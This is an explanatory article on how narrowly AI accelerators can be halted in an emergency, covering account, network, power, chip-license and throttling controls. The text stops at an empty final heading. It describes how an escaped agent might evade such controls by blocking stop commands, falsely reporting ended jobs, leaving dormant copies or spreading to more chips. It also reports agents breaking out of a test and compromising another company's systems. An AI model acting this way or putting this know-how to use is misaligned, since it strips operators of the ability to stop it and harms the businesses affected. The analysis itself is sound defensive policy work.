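# How Narrowly AI Accelerators Can Be Halted in an Emergency, and What Else Would Stop

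## What an emergency halt of AI accelerators would act on

An emergency halt of AI accelerators is an order or mechanism that stops the chips that run AI models from computing, or cuts off their power or network. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Governments and researchers are considering such halts in case an AI system escapes its operators' control, since any such system needs chips to run. Hospitals, banks, laboratories and ordinary businesses need the same chips, so the disruption a halt causes depends heavily on how small a share of the world's accelerators it can stop while leaving the rest running.

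In a hypothetical case, a software firm rents 40 servers in a commercial data center. Four of them run an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. The agent has begun breaking into other companies' computers, and the firm's engineers have lost control of it. In the same building, a hospital group rents 60 servers that help radiologists read scans, a bank rents 100 that screen card payments for fraud, and other customers use another 800. Someone with the authority to act calls the building's operator and asks what can be switched off.

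### From one chip to a fleet

The smallest unit the operator could stop is one accelerator chip. A server, which is a computer with its own memory and power supplies, typically holds eight accelerators. Servers stand in racks, cabinets whose contents share power feeds and network switches. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and it may take up a few racks or several halls. The next unit is the data center, which has its own grid connection and backup generators, followed by the cloud region, a group of data centers in one area that a provider sells as a single location. The largest unit is the fleet, which includes all the accelerators under one operator, one licensing scheme or one country's authority.

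*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. At that rate, the 8,000 accelerators in the hypothetical building draw about 10 megawatts. The catalog also gives estimates of roughly 500 data centers above that size and a few million high-performance AI chips worldwide, so a halt could affect anywhere from one chip to a few million.

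Customers are not divided along the same lines as the hardware. A tenant is a customer whose programs run on a provider's shared machines, and a workload is one such program or service. One tenant's workloads may sit in a dozen racks, and one rack may hold a dozen tenants. This is mostly because accelerators are too expensive to leave idle, so a provider gives each new job to whichever machines are free. Even a single machine may be shared. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, notes that a "server" may itself be one of several instances on the same hardware. Customers can also share machines indirectly. A hospital that rents no accelerators may buy a dictation service from a vendor, which sends the audio to a model company, whose machines answer the hospital's requests alongside those of thousands of other customers.

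The effect of a halt also depends on whether the chips are being used for training, which produces a model from data, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A large training run is a single job spread over a cluster whose chips must keep in step, so losing a few servers usually interrupts all of it. For inference, a provider runs many independent copies of a model, and when one stops the others carry on, so halting a dangerous model in use requires reaching every copy. Those copies can also sit in more places, because serving a model takes far less computing than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether US authorities could cut power to an escaped system, concludes that the sites able to run such a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce it. *Technical Requirements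 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities, and argues that once a dangerous model exists, governance has to focus on inference.

### Granularity, collateral damage and coverage

Any halt can be described by its granularity, collateral damage and coverage. Granularity is the size of the smallest unit the halt can stop without stopping anything else. Collateral damage is the legitimate computing it stops and the resulting harm. Coverage is the probability that it stops every running copy of the dangerous workload. Stopping most copies is not enough, because a single remaining copy may be able to continue or start others.

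The building's operator might face the choices below. All the numbers are invented, and the third column treats only the four known servers as dangerous.

| What the operator stops | Servers stopped | Legitimate servers lost | Assumed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four servers where staff found the agent | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| The two racks that hold those servers | 16 | 12 | 65% |
| Everything the software firm rents | 40 | 36 | 80% |
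| The whole building | 1,000 | 996 | 90% |

Let *C* be the set of servers running a copy of the agent, and *H* the set of servers the operator halts. Coverage is the probability that *H* contains all of *C*. Narrowing the halt by removing servers from *H* cannot raise coverage or the number of legitimate servers lost, and it tends to lower both.

Narrowing a halt does not always reduce its coverage. An operator who knows exactly where every copy runs can halt only those servers without losing any coverage. The tradeoff also applies only when one halt contains the other. The two racks and the firm's 40 servers overlap, but neither contains the other, and halting one tenant's servers can be better than halting whole racks. In the example, stopping the firm's servers catches every copy more often than stopping the racks, and it leaves the hospital and the bank running. The 36 legitimate servers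 it takes down all belong to the customer whose agent caused the trouble.

Halting the whole building instead of only the firm's servers raises coverage by ten points but stops another 960 servers, including all 160 that the hospital and the bank depend on. The last ten points represent copies elsewhere, which no halt of this building can reach. Counting servers is a crude measure of harm, since one server analyzing emergency scans may matter more than a hundred running overnight marketing jobs.

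*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists three assumptions behind the advice to "just switch it off": that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. If the second assumption is false, a halt does not cover all the components that pose the danger. If the third is false, the halt's collateral damage is worse than the danger it stops.

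How narrow a halt can be depends on what the operator can tell apart, as well as on wiring. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, as Perez explains, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer, including Americans. The models did not return worldwide until July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the company could halt individual models but not access for one class of user. This halted a service and left the underlying chips free for other work, but a halt of chips can also be too broad if, for example, the operator cannot tell which servers belong to a hospital.

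### The levels at which a stop can act

The operator can try other stops before cutting the power. In *AI Kill Switches*, an overview for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort stops by the level of the technology at which they act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. They observe that every level offers both narrow and broad stops. A network-level stop can block a single address or disconnect a great many, and an infrastructure-level stop can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

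The range is divided into five levels below. A license here is a signed digital permission that a chip must hold and periodically renew to run.

| Level | A narrow stop | A blunt stop | Who would usually carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Revoke one agent's credentials | Suspend everything a company runs | Cloud provider or software vendor |
| Model service | Cut off one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | Company serving the model |
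| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect a whole building | Data center operator or internet carriers |
| Infrastructure | Unplug one server | Cut power to the building | Data center operator or electric utility |
| Hardware | Let one chip's license lapse | Let every license in a fleet lapse | Chip maker or regulator, once such chips exist |

Other writers rank the levels from gentle to drastic. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating steps, which start with monitoring, continue through revoking credentials and shutting down models, and end with disconnection from the electrical grid, which they call the least precise and costliest step. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes classes of response that range from isolating particular systems, through shutting down networks and denying computing power, to switching off critical infrastructure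 and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

The ladder and the CSET overview are consistent, because how precisely power can be cut depends on who cuts it. The utility's switch serves the whole site, while a technician in the server hall can cut power to a single machine. An authority that can reach only the utility would therefore have to cut power to the whole site to halt any accelerator there.

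In the invented case, a halt at each level would have a different effect. Suspending the software firm's account would stop only its 40 servers. At the model-service level there may be nothing to switch off, since the firm runs its own copy of the model on rented machines. Colgan and colleagues built a scenario around this gap, in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm and keeps no operational control over the agent the firm builds from it. Blocking the four servers' network traffic would end the break-ins but leave the agent computing, while unplugging those servers would stop the agent too.

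Even then, part of an AI agent may keep running. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that passes the model's decisions on to other systems, and Perez notes that the two usually run on servers belonging to different firms. Halting accelerators stops the model, but the program can keep carrying out instructions the model has already issued. No switch at any level can recall a payment the program has made or a message it has sent.

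Which level to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking addresses, restricting access or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped a test environment without its operator noticing may require a combination of broader stops and more coordination among the owners of the affected systems. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive stop that would end it, and whom to call.

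### What operators can and cannot do in December 2026

Most of the controls at the first four levels already work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 control mechanisms for technical readiness. It classes a cloud provider's power to suspend accounts, restrict a customer's accelerators or refuse to run a model as deployable now. Providers use these powers routinely. Some vendors sell tools for narrower halts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that an AI monitor reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who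 must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Pulling a plug takes no new technology either. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", while doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Between those two scales, what a cutoff would stop depends largely on the layout of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists unplugging a whole data center and unplugging only particular chips or servers as separate options. It recommends against housing AI chips alongside other important computing, because cutting the building's power would shut down both.

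Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to controls that operators apply at the data center, but they give controls built into the hardware their lowest grade, for technology without a working prototype. Ansari also places off-switches embedded in chips at the research stage. Licenses added to existing chips through firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip, might be feasible sooner but would probably not be secure enough to withstand a government determined to defeat them. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, opposes kill switches, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them single points of failure. NVIDIA offers data center customers software that tracks their chips' locations, but Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the software cannot turn the chips off.

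Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found none in force that provides for halting the servers an AI system runs on, their chips or their power supply. An operator can already unplug the four servers, but it would do so under its own contracts and on its own judgment.

Whoever controlled a chip-level switch could disable other countries' computing, which many governments would refuse to accept. Chips already installed lack such switches, and newer ones would take years to replace them. The model may also have copied itself elsewhere before the halt. Gruetzemacher warns that it could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to start again when the halt ends.

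## Switches and speed limits built into the chip

Off-switches inside AI chips exist only as designs. The most detailed is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every new accelerator. Each block controls logic that the chip needs for ordinary work, such as a switch that routes data left or right, and lets that logic run only under a current license. When the license runs out, the logic stops and the chip can no longer compute correctly for anyone.

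Having many blocks protects against tampering. Defeating one block gains an attacker nothing while the others still work, and each sits so close to working logic that cutting out thousands of them would probably ruin the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Petrie mainly considers a secret project that has about $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A government that openly attacks chips in its possession is harder to defend against.

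### How a license keeps a chip running

Petrie's design has no "off" message. A chip needs repeated permission to carry on, and it gets that permission in five steps.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The allowance is a counter of how much more work the block will permit.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip collects the nonces and sends them out, probably through its owner, to an authorizer. This could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
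3. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce with a private key that it keeps secret. The signed reply is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the license matches the nonce it has just issued. If both checks succeed, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another valid license arrives.

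The nonce prevents an owner from recording a license and reusing it. With 128 random bits, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about one in ten trillion trillion, even after tens of trillions of licenses. A forger cannot sign a license with the public key in the chip, because that key can only check signatures.

How a halt would work depends partly on what the counter measures. An allowance counted in operations runs down only while the chip is busy, so a chip that sits idle but powered could keep its permission to run for months. A dangerous model could lie dormant on such a chip and still be able to run later. Counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, avoids most of this problem because the clock normally keeps ticking between jobs. Petrie recommended counting cycles in an earlier design. At 1,410 megahertz, a 30-day license would cover about 3.7 quadrillion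 cycles.

The earlier design works through firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they already had three fairly common security features: a check that firmware is genuine, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its data without power. In a later paper, Petrie acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat the firmware version, which is why the later design uses thousands of blocks.

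### What a license identifies

In Petrie's main hardware design, a license is valid for one nonce from one block on one chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a firmware version, in which the license carries the chip's permanent device ID and a serial number that must rise with every renewal. Neither license includes the name of a tenant, program or model. Petrie leaves to future work licenses that permit only particular models or approved workloads.

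This limits how precisely an authorizer could act in the invented data center, where a software firm's runaway agent occupies four of 1,000 servers. Those four servers hold 32 accelerators, the firm's 40 servers hold 320, and the building holds 8,000. In principle, the authorizer could refuse to renew authorization for the firm's 320 chips and renew the other 7,680, but it would need a list of the 320. Its own records might show only which data center company bought the 8,000 chips and the address where they were installed. Only the company knows which tenant is using which machine, and that can change from day to day. Without the company's help, the authorizer would have to halt the whole building, even though it can refuse each chip separately.

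A random nonce also carries no mark of the chip that produced it. If the authorizer refuses to renew the licenses of 32 of an owner's chips but renews the rest, the owner could submit nonces from the refused chips and let 32 less useful ones lapse. The authorizer would then control how many chips run, but not which ones. Petrie offers, for other reasons, two variants that would make each license work only on the chip the authorizer meant to approve. In one, each block builds its nonce from a permanent ID and a counter. In the other, each block shares its own secret key with the authorizer.

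A targeted halt therefore needs a registry that links chips to owners and sites. Ansari rates chip registries as a near-term prospect that needs engineering but no basic research, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. The closest existing system belongs to a manufacturer, NVIDIA, whose Fleet Intelligence software verifies chips' identity and location. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. The software covers over 100,000 data center GPUs, a small part of the world's millions.

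Location checks could help keep a registry accurate. The usual method times how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would likely cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends pairing it with a central registry. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks to catch smuggling to China. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, these checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but a circle of that size around a large city may contain dozens of data centers.

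### Refusing renewal and ordering a stop

Petrie chose a dead man's switch, a device that stops unless someone keeps it going, because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. The authorizer can still halt that chip by no longer signing renewals, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out.

With an active stop command, a chip runs until it receives a signed message to halt. The command could take effect within moments on any chip with a network connection, and legitimate users would be unaffected if the system that sends it broke down. But an escaped model or its human allies could block the message. Refusing a chip permission to keep running is harder to evade but slower, and it makes every legitimate user depend on the service that grants permission staying available.

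To estimate the delay, suppose that licenses last *L* days, that their expiry dates are spread evenly across the fleet, and that owners renew only on the last day. If the authorizer refuses every renewal, the share of chips halted after *t* days is *t*/*L*, reaching 100% on day *L*.

| License length | Halted after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3.3% | 50% |
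| 7 days | 0.6% | 14% | 100% |
| 1 day | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These shares overstate the early effect on a model in use. With 30-day licenses, a training run on 100 chips drawn at random from the fleet would lose its first chip after about seven hours on average. That might interrupt the run, but its operators could swap in another chip and resume. One hundred independent copies of a finished model, each on its own chip, are much harder to stop. The last copy would keep running for 29.7 days on average, and could move to chips with newer licenses in that time. Coverage would stay close to zero for most of the month.

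Shorter licenses are the obvious remedy, but they would also stop more chips if the licensing service broke down. The table applies to that case too, because a chip that receives no license stops whether the authorizer refused it or someone cut a cable. If the service failed for three days, 10% of the fleet would halt under 30-day licenses. Under one-day licenses, the whole fleet would halt by the end of the first day, including the machines that screen the bank's payments and help read the hospital's scans.

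Owners could protect themselves from an outage by renewing early. If everyone renewed a 30-day license with ten days left, an outage of up to ten days would stop nobody, but a refusal to renew would also take at least ten days to stop anyone. A dangerous workload would get the same margin as a hospital unless the authorizer gave different customers different terms. The authorizer would also have to limit how far ahead an owner can stock up on licenses, because stockpiled licenses would delay a halt too.

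Petrie would handle network failures by making licenses last long enough, for instance several days, to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a person carrying a storage device. This is sensible for Petrie's main purpose, making stolen or smuggled chips worthless, because a thief still loses the use of the chip when the license expires. It works less well in an emergency, because an AI system that is breaking into other companies' computers may do all its damage before the license expires.

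Very short licenses would also create a lot of traffic. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Hourly licenses would need about 280,000 a second. O'Gara and colleagues list the right license size, and how to check licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips, among the questions that still need research.

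A halt could be faster if the chips were in a known building. Each chip's allowance returns to zero at power-on, so a brief power cut would cancel every outstanding license on the site. The authorizer could then issue new licenses, starting with the hospital's and the bank's chips, and none to the software firm's. Everyone would still be interrupted, but the halt would narrow once the authorizer had sorted the chips. The reset is also a hazard in an ordinary blackout, because if a storm took down both the power and the network, the hospital's chips would come back without permission to run, however much remained on their old licenses.

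A chip can also keep running at reduced capacity when its license runs out. O'Gara and colleagues divide any licensing scheme into the license, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that either limits the chip or shuts it down once the license expires. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation proposal in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance, so an hour's work takes more than four days. Intel already sells some processors under a related scheme called On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock extra features.

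The meter could distinguish somewhat between workloads. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip might count, each typical of different work. For example, traffic between chips is heavy when a large model trains or runs across many accelerators. A limit on that traffic would severely slow such jobs but barely affect a small model on a single chip. However, it would select jobs by size, so it would also slow a bank training a large model for good reasons.

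### Four ways to slow a language model

The most developed version of throttling is in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton University. They looked for controls that would slow a language model sharply with little effect on other programs. They reject full-chip shutdown as a general answer because it also disables harmless work, and because people may have to decide before anyone is sure that the model is dangerous. A control with several settings would let people slow the model more as their suspicion grows.

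All four of their controls act on the chip's memory system. A GPU contains many processing cores, each with a small, fast store called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. All the cores also use a larger store, called the L2 cache, and the main memory, which is bigger and slower. Much of the time spent running a language model goes to moving numbers between these stores, so restricting that movement slows the model without changing the arithmetic circuits.

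The effect depends on what the model is doing. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches and repeatedly reuses data from the L2 cache. Decode does little arithmetic per fetch and spends more time waiting for data. The study measured how much each phase slowed when a control cut its resource to one-eighth or, for delay, increased it eightfold.

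| Control | How it works | Prefill slows by | Decode slows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | Bars new data from most of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | Holds each request for a set number of cycles | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Lets a core reach 4 of its 32 memory banks at a time | 63% | 17% |

No single control in the table slows both phases by 80%. If a request normally spends half its time in each phase, the delay control alone would make it take about three times as long, because prefill would run at nearly full speed. Slowing the whole request to a fifth of its speed would require restricting the cache size as well. Providers also process many requests together, and as a batch grows, decode starts to behave like prefill. In the study's tests, the more effective control changed somewhere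 between 512 and 1,024 tokens per batch. Whoever set the throttle would need to know roughly how the service was running or apply several controls at once.

If two controls each halve a model's speed and act independently, together they leave it at a quarter of its original speed. Most pairs in the study slowed the model less than expected from their separate effects, because both controls slowed the same part of the process. A few pairs slowed it more than expected. For instance, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory at the same time slows prefill disproportionately.

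The controls would add little hardware. Each needs at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), a negligible number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and each is based on mechanisms that processor designers already use. A control changes its setting in one clock cycle, but the model takes longer to settle at its new speed. Settling takes about 5,000 cycles under the shared-memory control. It takes about 80,000 when the cache is shrunk, because data already in the closed part stays usable until new data displaces it. At 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds, not the roughly 50 milliseconds that the paper gives.

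The error makes the design look slower than it is, but neither figure would matter much in an emergency. The controls need a trigger, and Ma and Forzani don't specify who or what would activate it. A trigger from outside the chip must carry cryptographic proof that it is genuine, and they expect checking that proof to cause most of the delay on the chip. Such a trigger is also a kind of stop command that an AI system or its allies could try to block, a weakness that Petrie's expiring licenses avoid.

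### How selective the throttle is

Ma and Forzani describe their controls as "workload-selective", and they tested this on six GPU programs that are not language models. The programs come from NVIDIA's published code samples for developers and cover scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three L2 controls slowed all six far less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory control did nearly as well, except on FDTD3d, a simulation program that also relies on shared memory. For comparison, the researchers switched off some of the chip's cores, and nearly everything slowed down together.

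This is good evidence that the controls can separate a language model from a graphics program, at least on a simulated chip. They cannot separate one language model from another, because the L2 cache serves the whole chip and the proposed cache-size control applies to all of it, regardless of which program is using it. If a hospital's dictation model shared an accelerator with a dangerous agent, the two would slow by about the same amount. Six samples at their default settings are also a narrow test of programs that are not language models. A small sample program may fit in an eighth of the cache, while a laboratory's full-size simulation may not. The study also did not test the image-recognition models that a radiology department would use.

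The shared-memory control avoids part of this problem because each core has its own shared memory. An operator could throttle only the cores that run the agent, provided that each tenant's work stays on separate cores. Cloud providers can already partition some chips among tenants in this way. But at its strongest setting, this control slowed decode, the stage that generates the answer, by only 17%, so an agent that spends most of its time writing code or text would barely slow down. The L2 delay slows decode the most, but it affects every tenant on the chip.

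Slowing a model also leaves it running. After an 80% cut in speed, an intrusion that would have taken an hour takes five, and 100 throttled chips still do the work of 20. An agent with access to spare accelerators could recover its speed by spreading to five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled system has to either work more slowly, which leaves time to investigate, or switch to a simpler and less capable model. Both help, particularly when the alarm may be false, because a hospital can tolerate an hour of slow dictation more easily than an hour without it. But they protect much less against a system that needs only a few minutes of computing to copy itself somewhere else.

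All the performance cuts come from a simulation of the NVIDIA A100, a 2020 chip. The researchers simulated the main calculations of three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and added up their running times to estimate the effect on complete requests. They expect the general pattern to hold on newer chips, which also depend on cached memory, but say the exact effects and the ranking of the controls may change. They also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip and that no software can reach the controls. No one can test those assumptions against a determined attacker until a manufacturer builds the controls.

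### Whether a switch creates a single point of failure

In NVIDIA's 2025 statement against kill switches, David Reber Jr. argues that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that the owner cannot remove, and calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers of protection so that no one weakness can bring down a system, but a kill switch is by design a single point of failure. Reber notes that CT scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar all contain the company's GPUs. His main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a government backdoor. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust in the products around it.

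NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off, but that does not make the argument wrong. It is strongest against switches that use an active stop command, because anyone who stole the key that signs such commands could shut down every chip that accepts them.

Petrie's design has no such command to steal. A thief with the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licenses, which would defeat the halt but leave hospitals running. To shut down legitimate chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block the licensing service until licenses expired. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft or loss would affect only part of the fleet.

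These measures do more to remove the single point of failure from the chip than from the system around it. If three of five keyholders must sign each license, a thief needs three keys, but any three holders who lose their keys, go offline or refuse to cooperate can stop all renewals. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery as hard as possible but lets any one holder halt the fleet. Ansari reports proposals that would require all or a majority of a group of governments to approve a chip's license, and suggests that this could reduce any single party's control over the kill capability. If licenses expire, however, requiring unanimity would increase that control, because any one government could stop the chips by withholding its signature.

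Having thousands of blocks also makes a chip harder to unlock, but not more dependable. If every block is essential, the failure of any one can disable the chip. With 10,000 blocks, keeping the risk of such a failure below one in 1,000 would require each block's chance of failure to be below about one in ten million. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to deal with the problem. That is plausible, since a modern chip already contains billions of transistors that have to work. Ansari describes a rival design that puts all the enforcement in one guarded processor that the chip's data must pass through. This design would be easier to protect from physical attack, but it would reintroduce a single point of failure inside the chip.

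Other supporters of on-chip security answer NVIDIA by distinguishing the kill switch from other on-chip security features. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, points to the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which ensures that a device runs only genuine firmware and operating systems and helps to deter theft while protecting the owner's privacy. CNAS accepts that some on-chip security designs are bad. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that built-in controls always weaken security, but unlike Apple's component, which serves the device's owner, an off-switch is meant to overrule them.

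The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, agrees with NVIDIA that chips should have no kill switches and defends location checks by arguing that they cannot affect a chip's operation. It says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft bill leaves out consumer hardware and postpones any decision on throttling until after a feasibility study.

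In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized an MIT Technology Review report that the bill was one of three chip security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defense authorization act. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told the magazine that NVIDIA's staff had privately accepted that the tracking was feasible: "yeah, of course we can do this". If the bill passes in this form, it will give US authorities a better idea of where accelerators are but no new way to stop them.

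## Stopping one customer or one job on shared machines

Cloud providers can already stop units much smaller than a chip, although they don't yet have chip licenses to withhold. The software that divides accelerators among customers can also take away a customer's share. The minimum size of that share depends on how the customers divide the hardware.

### How customers share accelerators

In the simplest arrangement, a customer rents whole servers. The provider supplies either the bare machine or a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) that takes up the entire server. A program called a hypervisor creates virtual machines and controls which physical resources each one gets. The smallest unit the provider can easily stop is one server, but the customer controls the software inside and can stop a single program. All the tenants in the invented data center rent whole servers.

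Smaller customers may need only part of a chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can split a chip that supports it into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own processing cores and part of the cache and main memory, so a crash in one partition leaves the other six running. An operator can end the programs in one partition and remove it without interrupting the others, but resetting the chip stops all seven. Suppose the agent held one partition on each of 32 fully rented chips, each split into seven. Removing the agent's partitions would stop 32 of the 224, while resetting the chips would also stop the other 192.

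In time-sharing, several programs take turns on the whole chip, each for a few thousandths of a second. No part of the hardware is reserved for any one program, so the smallest unit an operator can stop is a program, and the others then get more turns. Programs are less protected from each other than they are with partitions. In the basic form, they all share one pool of memory and a fault in one can crash the rest, so this form suits teams inside one company better than unrelated customers.

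NVIDIA also offers a mode called Multi-Process Service, in which several programs run on the chip at once. Killing one abruptly can corrupt or freeze the others, so an operator has to use a special command to end it safely.

Batching mixes customers' work most closely, because the accelerator runs a single program, the model server, for all of them. At each step, the server computes the next token for every request in the batch, since fetching the model's parameters from memory for 64 requests takes little more time than fetching them for one. The chip holds data from all 64 requests, but only the service's software records which customer sent each one.

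Only the software that batches requests can drop one customer without interrupting the others. If a chip is processing 64 requests together and each step takes 20 milliseconds, the software can leave out the unwanted request at the next step while the other 63 continue. Stopping the chip interrupts all 64. Large models are usually split across several accelerators, so stopping one chip can interrupt every request on that copy of the model.

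Stopping chips may also fail to stop the dangerous customer. When one copy of a model fails, the software that distributes requests usually sends new ones, including that customer's, to another copy. To block the customer by stopping chips, the operator would have to stop every copy, which would make the model unavailable to everyone.

### From revoking a key to cutting the network

An operator who knows which customer or job to halt can do so in several ways. The later methods tend to cause more disruption, but they rely on less of the software that a runaway agent might have taken over.

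Revoking a key or suspending an account is usually the least disruptive way to stop one customer. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service, and a model service can refuse new requests within seconds of revoking one. Other cloud services may take longer, because many accept temporary tokens that stay valid until they expire. Microsoft's identity system issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes by default, although some services can reject them sooner. Revoking a key cuts off every program that uses it, and a small firm may use one key for all its programs. The operator has to trust the provider's login system and assume that the agent has not stolen or created other keys.

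Revoking a key also doesn't stop machines that are already running. If the software firm's agent already has a model on its four servers, the agent can keep computing after the provider disables the key used to start them. The provider has to stop the job too, unless suspending the account shuts down the machines automatically.

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, also ends them. Slurm is common in research clusters and Kubernetes in commercial clouds. Both normally signal a job to finish, then force it to end if it is still running after a set time, 30 seconds by default. An operator can skip the wait. The job loses any work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, while unrelated jobs keep running.

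The scheduler works through the operating system on each machine, so an agent that controls that system could block an order to stop a job or falsely report that the job has ended. Kubernetes can also undo a stop even when no agent interferes. Operators often set it to keep a fixed number of copies of a program running, and it replaces any copy that disappears, so the operator has to delete that instruction as well as the copy. Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone ordering a shutdown to answer several questions, including how to verify that it worked.

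A provider can force a customer's virtual machine to shut down without the cooperation of the operating system inside it. The hypervisor stops giving the virtual machine processor time, usually within seconds, whatever the software inside is doing. An ordinary shutdown needs the operating system to cooperate and can take minutes. In a forced shutdown, the customer loses everything running on the virtual machine, including harmless programs and unsaved work. The operator has to trust the hypervisor and the provider's control software, but nothing that belongs to the customer. A rented bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the provider cuts its power through a small management controller on the server's circuit board.

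Resetting an accelerator usually takes seconds and clears the copy of the model in its memory. NVIDIA's standard tool will not reset a chip that a program is using, so the operator has to end the programs first and rely on the driver, the software through which the server controls the chip. On NVIDIA chips from before 2020, a reset may also have to include every accelerator connected to the target by a fast link, which can interrupt other work. After a reset, the agent's program can load the model again within minutes unless the operator has also blocked the customer.

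Cutting a server's network connection can take effect in well under a second, and it depends on the network switch or card rather than the server's own software. Everyone using that server loses contact with it. A training job spread across many servers stalls, but a model that fits on one server can keep computing. For a server with a single tenant, disconnection may still be the best first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. The operator can then end the job or shut down the machine while the agent is cut off from the network.

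### NVIDIA Sentry on BlueField-4

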